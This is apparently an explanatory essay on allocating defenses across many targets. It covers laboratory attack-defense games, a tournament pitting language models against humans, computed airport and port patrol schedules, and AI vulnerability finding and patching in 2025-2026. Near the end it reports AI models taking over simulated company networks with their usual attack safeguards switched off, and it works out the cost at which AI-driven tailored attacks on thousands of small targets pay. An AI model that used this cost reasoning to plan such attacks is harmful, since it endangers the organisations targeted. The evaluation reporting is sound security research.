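In *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) tested the weakest-link objective with 96 Purdue undergraduates and four targets. The defender received 200 tokens for holding all four targets, and the attacker received 40 or 80 tokens for taking at least one. Each side could spend up to the value of its own prize and lost whatever it spent. Half of the students played under the winner-take-all rule and half under the lottery rule. Each student played 20 rounds at each attacker prize, switching roles after 10 and facing a randomly chosen opponent every round.

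The table compares the attackers' choices with the predictions, which are opposite under the two rules.

| Rule and attacker's prize | No attack | One target | Two or three | All four | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all, 40 | 28% | 61% | 5% | 6% | One target 80% of the time, otherwise none |
| Winner-take-all, 80 | 11% | 70% | 7% | 12% | Always one target |
| Lottery, 40 | 10% | 44% | 22% | 24% | Always all four |
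| Lottery, 80 | 5% | 46% | 17% | 32% | Always all four |

Under the winner-take-all rule, attackers struck at most one target 89 percent of the time with the smaller prize and 81 percent with the larger one. (The abstract of an earlier version, *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010), says that attackers struck a single target more than 80 percent of the time. In the later tables, the share is above 80 percent only if it includes the rounds with no attack.)

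These percentages also seem to leave out attacks with less than one token. If every positive amount counts, attackers attacked an average of 1.6 targets with the smaller prize and 2 with the larger one. Sending a few tiny forces makes sense if defenders sometimes leave targets undefended.

#### Concentrating when chance decides

Under the lottery rule, attackers concentrated on a single target far more often than they spread their force over all four. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally focus on the number of targets they need to win, which here was one. The same habit would explain why attackers came so close to the equilibrium under the winner-take-all rule, where concentrating on one target is correct. Their success under that rule may therefore be weak evidence that they understood the game.

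The mistake of attacking only one target doesn't lower the attacker's chance of success much. In the equilibrium with the smaller prize, the defender puts about 16 tokens on each target and the attacker spends about 13 in all. The attacker succeeds 52 percent of the time if it spreads those 13 tokens evenly and 44 percent if it sends them all to one target.

To estimate the cost in practice, Kovenock and colleagues matched the attackers' choices against randomly drawn defender choices. They first excluded attackers who spent more than twice the predicted amount. Among the rest, those who struck one target earned 3.8 tokens on average with the smaller prize, compared with 6.7 for those who struck all four. With the larger prize, the averages were 23.4 and 29.5. The difference almost disappeared when they included the heavy spenders, who often attacked all four targets.

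The students attacked one target with full force even when superior force didn't decide the contest. So if every known attack on a set of pipelines has hit one place with full force, a defender should be careful about concluding that superior force decides such contests.

#### Overspending and gaps

The defenders behaved more as predicted, except that they usually spent too much. The table gives total spending in tokens over the four targets, with the predicted values in brackets.

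| Rule and attacker's prize | Guarded all four | Guarded some | Guarded none | Average spending | Held everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all, 40 | 87% (100%) | 7% | 6% | 98 (80) | 67% (60%) |
| Winner-take-all, 80 | 62% (62.5%) | 8% | 30% | 63 (62.5) | 32% (31%) |
| Lottery, 40 | 92% (100%) | 3% | 5% | 78 (64) | 49% (48%) |
| Lottery, 80 | 84% (83%) | 4% | 12% | 77 (52) | 32% (26%) |

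Defenders rarely guarded only some of the targets, which in theory they should never do. When the attacker's prize was large, they left every target unguarded about as often as the theory predicts. A utility company or a hospital usually can't give up like this, because it has a duty to keep trying.

The extra spending made defenders somewhat more secure. With the smaller prize and the winner-take-all rule, they held every target 67 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 60 percent. But their average net gain was 36 tokens instead of the predicted 40, because the additional guards cost more than they saved. Defenders did worst under the lottery rule with the larger prize, where they could expect to break even but lost about 14 tokens per round.

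Attackers also overspent, and with the smaller prize under the winner-take-all rule they lost an average of 4.5 tokens per round. Deterrence worked slightly better than predicted, in that attackers stayed away more often, but when they did attack they spent about 24 tokens instead of the predicted 20. A defender therefore can't rely on every attacker to calculate profits correctly.

Explanations for overspending in contests include mistakes, impulsiveness and the pleasure of winning. All of these could affect real defenders too, but whether overspending would hurt them depends on what else they could do with the money. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, nobody could overspend because tokens had no other use.

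### Thinking a few steps ahead

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*, asked a much larger group of people to play once, without practice. The players were 4,605 students from game theory classes in 25 countries and 1,928 readers of the Israeli business newspaper *Calcalist*. Each divided 120 troops among six battlefields. A website matched each player's allocation against all the others in the same tournament. Players scored one point for each field they won, and a tied field counted as a loss for both. The only prize was that the top three players would have their names announced.

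There are more than 230 million ways to divide the troops, too many for anyone to compare. Arad and Rubinstein argue that people simplify the problem by deciding on a few features of a plan separately, and that they reason about each feature in steps.

One feature is how many fields a player seriously contests. The obvious plan is to put 20 soldiers on each of the six fields. A player who expects this can put 24 on each of five fields and win all five, and a player who expects that response can put 30 on each of four fields and win those four. The second feature is how many soldiers a player sends to the remaining fields. One soldier is enough to win a field that the opponent left empty, and two are enough if the opponent anticipated this and sent one.

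*Multi-dimensional reasoning in competitive resource allocation games* (Arad and Penczynski, 2024) provides more direct evidence of this kind of thinking. Arad and Penczynski had people play similar games in teams of two and read the messages that teammates sent each other before they chose a plan. The vast majority of players thought about features of a plan instead of comparing complete plans.

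The most common choice in Arad and Rubinstein's tournaments was the even split, 20 troops on each of the six fields, followed by 30 troops on each of four fields. The fourth most common was to send all 120 troops to one field, which can win at most that field. The winning allocation put 31 troops on each of three fields, 23 on a fourth and 2 on each of the last two. The next table shows its calculated results against some simple plans when positions are random.

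| Opponent's allocation | Average number of fields the winning allocation takes |
|---|---|
| 20 on each of six fields | 4 |
| 24 on each of five | 3.5 |
| 30 on each of four | 4 |
| 40 on each of three | 3 |

The allocation puts 31 troops on some fields, which narrowly beats the popular choice of 30, and two on others, which takes fields that opponents have abandoned. Arad and Rubinstein conclude that the most successful players reasoned two or three steps ahead about the main features of their allocation. Reasoning further ahead doesn't necessarily help, because the best plan depends on how many steps ahead the opponents reason.

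#### What equilibrium theory says about the same game

Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski (2024), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*, found an equilibrium that uses the pairing method from the earlier 20-against-10 example but needs only one random number. The player divides the six fields into three pairs and assigns 40 troops to each pair. The player then draws a number from 0 to 40, puts that many troops on one field of each pair, and puts the rest on the other. If the number is 13, the allocation is 13, 27, 13, 27, 13 and 27.

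Against this plan, any allocation with no more than 40 troops on a field wins an average of 120/41, or about 2.9, fields, so the tournament's winning allocation would do no better than the even split. It won because so many of its opponents were predictable, and a defender can't count on attackers being equally predictable.

The theory rules out very few individual allocations. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski prove that every allocation with at most 40 troops on each field is part of some equilibrium, while an allocation that uses only one or two fields never is. By this standard, choosing the even split once isn't a mistake, but choosing it so regularly that opponents can prepare for it would be.

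To get a sharper prediction, they simulated two players who learn. In each of 50 million rounds, both players chose the best response to everything the opponent had done so far. By the end, the simulated players had used the even split most often, as people did. Eight of the nine most common human choices were among the 30 that the simulation used most, the exception being to send everything to one field. The winning human allocation ranked only 272nd, which fits the idea that it was good against this particular crowd but not especially good in general.

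People seem able to find sensible individual allocations without much practice. Choosing among them with the right probabilities is harder, but it protects a defender from an attacker who thinks one step further. A security manager who chooses each week's allocation by intuition would probably do better using a random number table to choose it.

### Language models against human players

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are trained on a great deal of text about game theory. To test whether this helps them play, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, held three tournaments in which 215 people entered at least one valid allocation. In each match, two presidential candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate with more trips to a state wins it, a tie splits it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. Each entrant submitted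 one allocation per tournament, which played once against every other allocation.

The first tournament had 205 human entries. The second combined human entries with one allocation from each of several popular language models. The third had equal numbers of human and model allocations. Human entries took all of the top ten places in both mixed tournaments.

The second tournament is weak evidence by itself, because a few models among 207 human entries would probably miss the top ten even if they played as well as the humans. The third is better evidence because it had equal numbers of human and model entries. The winner of the human-only tournament won 81 percent of the available points, while the winner of the third won about 86 percent, assuming that each side had 207 entries. This suggests that the models' allocations were easier to beat.

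The winning allocation in the human-only tournament was 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13. It puts 85 of the 100 trips into five states, the fewest that make a majority, and a few trips into each of the other four in case the opponent has abandoned them. It would beat an even split of 11 trips per state by winning those five. Dagaev and colleagues find that the models' allocations were simpler and more stereotyped, while people more often used well-judged rules of intermediate complexity, like this one. Human players who reasoned very deeply did no better than those who reasoned very shallowly.

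The human players could submit a different allocation to each tournament, but most barely changed theirs when the models joined. They seem to have planned around the rules of the game rather than their opponents. A defender who likewise didn't adjust when attackers began using AI systems could miss new patterns in their attacks to exploit, though a defender who allocates using equilibrium probabilities wouldn't need to adjust.

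One set of tournaments is weak evidence about AI systems in general. Each model's allocation was fixed before play, so its score depended on how well it guessed the other entrants' allocations. The tournaments didn't test whether a model can randomize or learn from an opponent over many rounds. Both sides had equal budgets and needed a majority to win, so the results don't show how a model would play with a smaller budget or attack a weakest-link system. Human entries closed in November 2025, and newer models may do better.

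How well an AI system plays may also depend on whether it must rely on its own reasoning or can write and run a program. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski's simulated players had no knowledge of strategy, but they arrived at a mixture of about 11,000 allocations by repeating a simple rule millions of times. A language model that could run such a simulation would have little need to guess. Dagaev and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which models played closer to equilibrium than people did in a game of guessing a number based on everyone's average guess. A defender mainly needs to play close to equilibrium, which is a different skill from beating a particular group of people.

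### From eight boxes to a thousand targets

None of these experiments varied the number of targets, which was four in one, six in another, and eight or nine in the rest. They support several predictions about how people behave with a given set of targets, but they don't test how much more of an advantage the defender needs as targets are added. A direct test would hold both budgets constant and compare, for example, 4 targets with 40.

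The defenders were also weaker than most real defenders hope to be. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, the stronger side had 1.7 times the weaker side's resources. In the weakest-link experiment, the defender's prize was at most five times the attacker's. In theory, under the winner-take-all rule, a defender with four targets needs a prize 20 times the attacker's to have a 90 percent chance of holding them all. No student was that secure, so the experiments can't show whether people who are rarely attacked stay careful.

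Rare failures are hard to study in experiments with few rounds. If a defense fails 1 percent of the time, a player has an 82 percent chance of seeing no failure in 20 rounds. A player who then cut the guards in half might see no failure in the next 20 rounds either, and wrongly conclude that the cut was safe.

The stakes were small too. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, a box was worth 12.5 cents to the stronger player and 25 cents to the weaker one, and students went home with about $25. They risked little money by trying an odd allocation or abandoning every target for a round. Someone responsible for a power station might be more careful or might overspend even more, and we can't tell which from experiments that pay students small amounts.

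Laboratory players also had better information than most defenders. They knew what counted as winning, and after every round they saw exactly what the opponent had done. Without that feedback, real defenders could easily repeat themselves more than the students did and take longer to notice that an attacker has learned their pattern.

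## Deployed systems: computed patrol schedules

Since August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to decide which entrance roads get a checkpoint. They never have enough checkpoints for every road, so the program chooses roads at random, picking the more important ones more often. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California built ARMOR with the police. The group also built IRIS for US air marshals, PROTECT for Coast Guard boats and PAWS for rangers who protect wildlife from poachers.

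All four systems use a leader-follower model, in which an attacker may learn the odds by watching patrols but doesn't know which schedule was drawn for that day.

### How ARMOR makes a schedule

ARMOR's inputs come from police and other experts, who estimate for each road what an attack would be worth to the police and to the attacker, with and without a checkpoint. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, give an example in which the attacker gains 30 and the defender loses 20 if the target is unguarded, and the attacker loses 10 and the defender gains 5 if it is guarded. The real values, which are secret, depend on the damage an attacker could do from that road and on its traffic, since a checkpoint is more likely to miss someone on a busy road.

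The program then computes the guarding probabilities that work best against an attacker who knows them. Suppose the police have one checkpoint for two roads. The first road has the values above, and at the second the attacker gains 10 if it is unguarded and loses 10 if it is guarded. If the police choose a road by tossing a fair coin, the attacker expects to gain 10 on the first road and nothing on the second. If they guard the first road with probability two-thirds, the attacker expects to gain only 3.3 on either. This levels the attacker's expected gains, as in the earlier example with targets worth 10, 5 and 1.

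Because the police also don't know who might attack, they can enter several types of attacker, each with its own probability and values. For example, they might enter a 20 percent chance of a well-funded group and an 80 percent chance of an amateur. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) reports a test with two types in which the computed odds stayed the same whether the chance of one type was 10 percent or 90 percent.

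In the last step, the program randomly draws a set of checkpoint locations for each time slot and shows it to the police. Pita and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints and three possible locations, A, B, and C, where A and B matter much more than C. The program might choose A and B 70 percent of the time, A and C 15 percent, and B and C 15 percent. A and B would then each have a checkpoint 85 percent of the time, and C 30 percent.

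Officers can override the draw, but frequent overrides would distort the probabilities. If they ruled out checkpoints at C, for example, A and B would always have one and C would always be unguarded. The program warns officers about changes like this. According to Jain and colleagues, the airport police chose to leave the schedules as they were.

IRIS solves a harder scheduling problem, because there are tens of thousands of flights a day and each marshal has to fly a round trip. Experts would also take too long to estimate values for every flight. In a test with 2,571 flights, they would have had to supply 10,284 numbers. They instead rated general attributes of flights, which took 114 entries and would take no more for a larger number of flights.

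PROTECT drops the assumption that attackers always choose the best target. It assumes that they usually prefer better targets but sometimes make mistakes.

### What the evaluations found

Jain and colleagues used the airport's own game models to compare computed schedules for bomb-sniffing dogs with schedules that treated all terminals alike. They scored each schedule, with higher scores being better for the police.

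| Schedule | Dog units | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All terminals equally likely | 6 | −1.47 |
| Computed odds | 3 | 1.11 |
| Computed odds | 5 | 3.38 |
| Computed odds | 6 | 4.41 |

Three dog units scheduled with computed odds scored higher than six spread evenly across the terminals. But the scores come from the same values and assumptions about attackers that produced the odds, so they can't test those assumptions. Equal treatment is also a weak comparison, since an experienced officer would probably send more dogs to the busiest terminals. In a similar test for air marshals, which used real flights but invented values, equal treatment scored 19 percent worse than the computed odds in the largest region.

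The comparison with the airport's earlier checkpoint schedules is more convincing. Officers used to rotate checkpoints among the roads with some random changes, but they never used the same road two days in a row. An attacker who saw a checkpoint on the most valuable road on Monday therefore knew there would be none there on Tuesday. Jain and colleagues simulated attackers who looked for such patterns for up to 100 days, and the computed schedules did better than imitations of the old ones. The size of the benefit depends on the estimated values, but attackers can exploit a predictable gap in checkpoints whatever those values are.

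#### Arrests and quiet years

The police also found more at the checkpoints after they began using ARMOR. They recorded 4 drug offenses in the 15 months before and 30 in 2008. In one stop in January 2009, they found 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. Jain and colleagues warn against reading too much into these figures, partly because the number of checkpoints changed over the period. Most people carrying drugs to an airport have probably not studied its checkpoints for weeks, so catching them is weak evidence of how the schedule would work against someone who had. The police could also have counted a fall in violations as a success, since it might have meant that the checkpoints were deterring people.

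A controlled trial would have to switch between old and new schedules for months while everything else stayed the same. Jain and colleagues decided against one, partly because attackers respond to the security they have seen over time. If the schedule kept switching, attackers would respond to a mixture of the two.

The rarity of attacks is an even bigger obstacle. Suppose an airport has a 5 percent chance of an attack each year and a better schedule would halve that chance. The chance of five years without an attack would rise from 77 to 88 percent, so five such years at one airport would be almost no evidence that the schedule worked.

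#### Boats and a mock attacker

The U.S. Coast Guard oversees security at 361 ports, according to its *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012). It first tested PROTECT in Boston, chosen partly for its relatively simple geography, as Defense Media Network reports. The Coast Guard found that PROTECT's schedules removed patterns common in the old ones and sent more patrols to the most valuable sites.

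A team posing as attackers also compared the patrols before and after the change, and judged the new ones a better deterrent. Such a team can notice patterns that the designers missed, but its members are professionals imagining what a terrorist would notice, and they know they are evaluating the patrols. A good result in Boston doesn't guarantee one in a port with more complicated waterways.

#### Snares that rangers can count

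Poaching is common enough to measure, so researchers have tested PAWS in protected areas in Uganda and Cambodia. They sent rangers to places the model rated as high or low risk, without telling them the ratings, and compared what the rangers found. This is a fairer test than counting arrests at an airport, because the ratings can't affect how hard the rangers search.

Testing whether a model can predict where poachers set snares does not show whether random patrols reduce poaching. To learn that, researchers would have to compare similar areas with and without random patrols over several seasons. Even then, a fall in the number of snares found could mean that poachers had moved to another park or hidden their snares better.

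#### What continued use shows

Jain and colleagues suggest that the most conclusive evidence for their systems may be that agencies adopted them and kept using them. The air marshals' own evaluation led to a pilot program, though its details are secret. Tambe said in 2016 that all the applications were still in use, with PROTECT running in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston (Route Fifty, *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security*, 2016). Continued use is good evidence that officers can work with random schedules and find them less trouble than making their own, but it is weaker evidence of fewer attacks, because the agencies can't observe deterred attacks any better than outsiders can.

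### Too many plans to list

A scheduler could in principle list every possible plan and compute the best odds for each. The list soon becomes too long. With 20 identical units, the number of ways to divide them among n targets is

(n + 19)!/(20! × (n − 1)!).

This is a special case of a general formula in *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026).

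| Targets | Ways to divide 20 units |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 million |
| 20 | 69 billion |
| 100 | 25 billion trillion |

Patrol schedulers can avoid most of this complexity because, in their models, the result of an attack depends only on whether the attacked target has a guard, not on where the other guards are. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues (2012) explain in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* that the program can therefore work with one number per target, the chance that it is guarded. With ten guards and 100 targets, it needs 100 numbers instead of 17 trillion combinations. Restrictions such as the marshals' round trips make the problem harder, but Jain and colleagues still solved games with thousands of flights and hundreds of marshals in less than 15 minutes.

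In a Blotto game, the attacker can divide its force too, and the amount of force at each target matters. In 2016, Ahmadinejad and colleagues found the first efficient algorithm for two players with whole units, meaning one whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the numbers of targets and units. Kaźmierowski notes in *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (2025) that the method is still too slow for large games.

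In 2017, Behnezhad and colleagues published a much faster method. It treats a plan as a path through the targets in order and tracks only how many units are left at each step. With 20 units and 100 targets, about 23,000 numbers are enough to describe any mixture of paths, instead of one number for each of the 25 billion trillion plans. The count grows with the square of the number of units, so a planner dividing a million dollars would do better to use thousand-dollar units than single dollars.

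Kaźmierowski extends this method to games in which units cost money. The extension adds one imaginary target that holds whatever a side decides not to spend.

#### When each target has its own game

A defender also has to decide how to use its guards once they reach a target. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* models this as a smaller game at each target, with payoffs that depend on how many units each side sent there. If the overall result is the sum of the results at the targets and units cannot be divided, an equilibrium exists and efficient methods can find it.

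An algorithm that is efficient in theory can still be slow in practice. With 35 targets and budgets of 125 and 70, a standard solver took 80 minutes. A method in which two simulated players learn from repeated play came close to equilibrium in two minutes. With 50 targets and budgets of 200 and 100, the standard solver had not produced a solution after seven hours, while the learning method took about two and a half.

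If the overall result is the result at the worst target, an equilibrium may not exist when both sides divide their forces among targets. One does exist, and can be computed efficiently, when units can't be split and only the defender has forces to divide. Here, "worst" means the target with the worst average result. Protecting that target is easier than protecting a true weakest link, because a small risk at each of many targets can add up to a large risk of losing at least one.

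#### When there are many players

Bichler and Ghosh prove that games with many players, each with its own values for the targets, belong to a much harder class. Even when each player has only three units, closely approximating an equilibrium is as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The difficulty comes from how the players' choices affect each other rather than from the number of plans, since three units can be divided among 100 targets in only 171,700 ways. The problem is easy when each player has one unit and ties are split evenly, and the case of two units is still open.

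This result concerns the hardest cases, so some games with many players may still be easy to solve. A defender facing several attackers can also treat them as one attacker with their combined forces and use a two-player algorithm to limit its average loss. However, it may then prepare for a much stronger attack than the attackers could make separately.

### How far the patrol systems carry over

The patrol systems show that an agency can run a random schedule every day with too few guards to cover every target, but not that the same number of guards would be enough for many more targets. Suppose every target has the values from Jain and colleagues' example, and the defender has six guards. The next table shows the expected gain of an attacker who strikes once, and how many guards would reduce that gain to zero.

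| Targets | Chance that a target is guarded | Attacker's expected gain | Guards needed for zero gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 0 | 6 |
| 16 | 37.5% | 15 | 12 |
| 80 | 7.5% | 27 | 60 |
| 800 | 0.75% | 29.7 | 600 |

To make attacks unprofitable, the defender has to increase the number of guards in proportion to the number of targets. With these values, however, the defender's loss from a single attack can't exceed 20, even with 800 targets and no guards.

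That limit disappears if the attacker can strike several places at once. With six guards at eight targets, a single attack has a 25 percent chance of hitting an unguarded one. If the attacker strikes three targets together, the chance that at least one is unguarded rises to 64 percent. Poaching is closer to this case because many poachers may set snares in the same park on the same night, though each snare usually does limited damage.

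The patrol models also have no variable for the attacker's strength. A target is either guarded or not, and a guard counts the same against one armed person as against a dozen, unless experts change the estimated values by hand. A defender therefore can't use these systems to work out how many more guards it would need if the attacker's resources doubled.

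## Observed record: AI attack and defense of software, 2025 and 2026

Attack and defense are easier to study in software than at an airport, where deterred attackers leave no trace. Many software flaws enter a public record when someone finds or patches them, and researchers can run the same attack on a simulated network many times. AI systems now do much of this work for both attackers and defenders. Their record in 2025 and 2026 is early evidence on whether one defense protects many targets and whether attackers have the resources to strike more than a few.

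### Finding flaws and fixing them

In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and patch flaws without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems together found 54 of them and patched 43. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote 11 patches for them. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent.

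The teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. DARPA gives an average cost of $152 per task, which counts each successful submission separately even when several teams succeeded with the same flaw. Total spending on computing was $359,000, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. This is still cheap for a defense that every user of the software can install, although the figure excludes the work of building the systems. Planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that have survived years of review. In a follow-up program that ended in March 2026, the finalists found 83 flaws in real software, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

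In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began a much larger effort called Project Glasswing. It let about 50 partner organizations search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that a later survey of partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. Neither total comes with a count of the flaws the partners fixed.

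There are better figures for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic uses its own models to search this software for vulnerabilities and publishes a running count. The table compares the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, some of them taken from Coopersmith (2026), with those that Anthropic (2026) gave in November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
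|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers 3,491 more reports, and they patched 532 flaws. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. Many reports may be recent, though, so the share patched will probably rise.

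Most of the possible flaws haven't reached a maintainer. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 94 percent of those. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws.

#### Who has to do the fixing

Organizations that own their code fix flaws faster than open-source maintainers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers who used another Claude model to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about four times as many as open-source maintainers patched in the five months between May and November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership, since open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

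Sharing patches still leaves a defender with every kind of software to protect, as in the earlier example of a company with ten kinds. Anthropic has sent reports of flaws to 680 projects and can search them all with the same model, but a maintainer who knows one project usually can't step in to fix another. The projects can therefore share a defense for finding flaws, but fixing them still depends on people who are tied to one target.

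#### How long a patch takes

In May, Anthropic said that severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably higher, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 severe flaws reported to them by then, and an average over patched flaws leaves out the slow cases.

Users then have to install the patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that in 2025 an official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency that worked with DARPA on the contest, told reporters that patching a flaw takes an average of 491 days in health care and 60 to 90 days in other sectors. A system that writes a patch in 45 minutes hardly shortens a 491-day delay if most of that time is spent testing the patch and waiting until a hospital can turn off its machines.

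The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organizations to find and deal with flaws in internet-connected systems "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. By convention, software companies keep a newly found flaw private for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out, to give users time to update. This delay becomes riskier if attackers can use AI systems to find the same flaw before it ends.

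#### Disputes over the numbers

Bruce Schneier, one of the specialists who warned in 2003 about Microsoft's dominance, complained in June that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims. He also noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, finds only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, up by 15 since September. Anthropic's own total is 629, which may be higher partly because the company updates the ledger in occasional batches. VulnCheck also reports that curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic service. That service leaves more of the checking to maintainers, so the rejections don't directly contradict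 the 94 percent that outside firms confirmed, but they do mean more work for maintainers who were already short of time.

As far as VulnCheck can tell, attackers have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. But it could also mean that the fixes came in time, or that attackers mostly know about other flaws, which would fit Rescorla's argument.

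### Protecting code without finding its flaws

A defender can also reduce the code that outsiders can reach. Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects and reported 493 issues, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026). In 94 cases, a combination of settings disabled a security control without warning, and one such conflict had existed for 21 years.

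The clearest result came from OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. After two rounds of changes, someone could reach about a fifth less code before logging in. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* quotes Anthropic's argument that this approach lowers the risk from every unknown flaw in the removed code at once.

In the earlier model of two sides searching for the same flaws, removing exposed code reduces the total number of flaws rather than the number the defender has missed. If a program has 100 flaws spread evenly through its exposed code, removing a fifth of that code leaves 80. Against an attacker who can find ten, the defender then has to find 72 flaws instead of 90 to keep the average number of zero-days at one. This helps the defender, but many flaws remain for an attacker who needs only one.

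### How far an AI attacker gets on its own

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can take over simulated company networks without human help. Taking over one network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

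The table adds results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). The exact counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Defenses during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
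| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automated only |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Automated only |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated only |

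With ten attempts each, luck could explain the difference between three successes and six, but the increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to the two Astra models is much too large to be luck. Even so, a model that succeeded only 80 percent of the time would have a 7 percent chance of succeeding in all 12 of 12 attempts.

#### What a human defender might add

None of these networks had human defenders. In the first two, the models also faced no penalty for setting off alarms, which matters a great deal in a long attack. An intruder who must complete 32 steps has a weakest-link problem too, because failure at any step can end the attack.

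The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded 60 percent of the time. If it had also faced a 5 percent chance of being caught and removed at each step, its chance of finishing would have fallen to about 12 percent. With a 10 percent chance, it would have fallen to about 2 percent. These figures are rough because they assume that the chances of capture are independent and that the intruder doesn't become more careful. But they suggest that results from undefended networks are of little use in predicting how an attack would go against an organization with a good security team.

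Zero Energy was a harder test because AISI had not planted any route to success and the network had stronger controls, including software that automatically protected individual machines. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that a model could evade a capable security team, but he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

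AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from assisting with attacks. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with its successor, and that the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore buy about two and a half times as many of these attacks with the newer model.

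#### The defender's head start

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview partly so that defenders could use it first. This head start helps only if defenders have time to fix the flaws they find, as in the earlier flaw-search example, and that time may be short. In July 2026, AISI found that models anyone can download and run were closer to the leading models in cyber tests than in 2025, when they lagged by 6 to 10 months. It cautioned that downloadable models might not match the leading models' more recent jumps as quickly.

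Almost seven months after Glasswing began, open-source maintainers had patched 12 percent of the reported flaws. If downloadable models catch up in less time than that, attackers could start searching for flaws while most of the reported ones are still unpatched.

### Whether tailored attacks on thousands of targets pay

Previously, a defender could leave a thousand minor targets unguarded if the attacker could strike only once. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a position paper by Zhuo, Ding and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that AI is removing this option.

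The argument begins with the labor of preparing an attack, which takes skilled people about as long whether the target software has a hundred users or a million. Attackers have therefore worked by hand on valuable targets and used generic tools on everyone else. Small organizations with unusual systems were often safe because nobody thought they were worth the effort. AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, can do this work at little extra cost per target. They don't need to be very good at it, because an attacker who tries thousands of targets can profit even if most attempts fail.

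An attack is worth trying when the chance of success times the value of the target is more than the attempt costs. A human team that spends $50,000 on each tailored attack and succeeds half the time would only go after targets worth more than $100,000. An agent that costs $168 per attempt can profitably attack any target worth more than $16,800 if it succeeds 1 percent of the time, or more than $1,680 if it succeeds 10 percent of the time.

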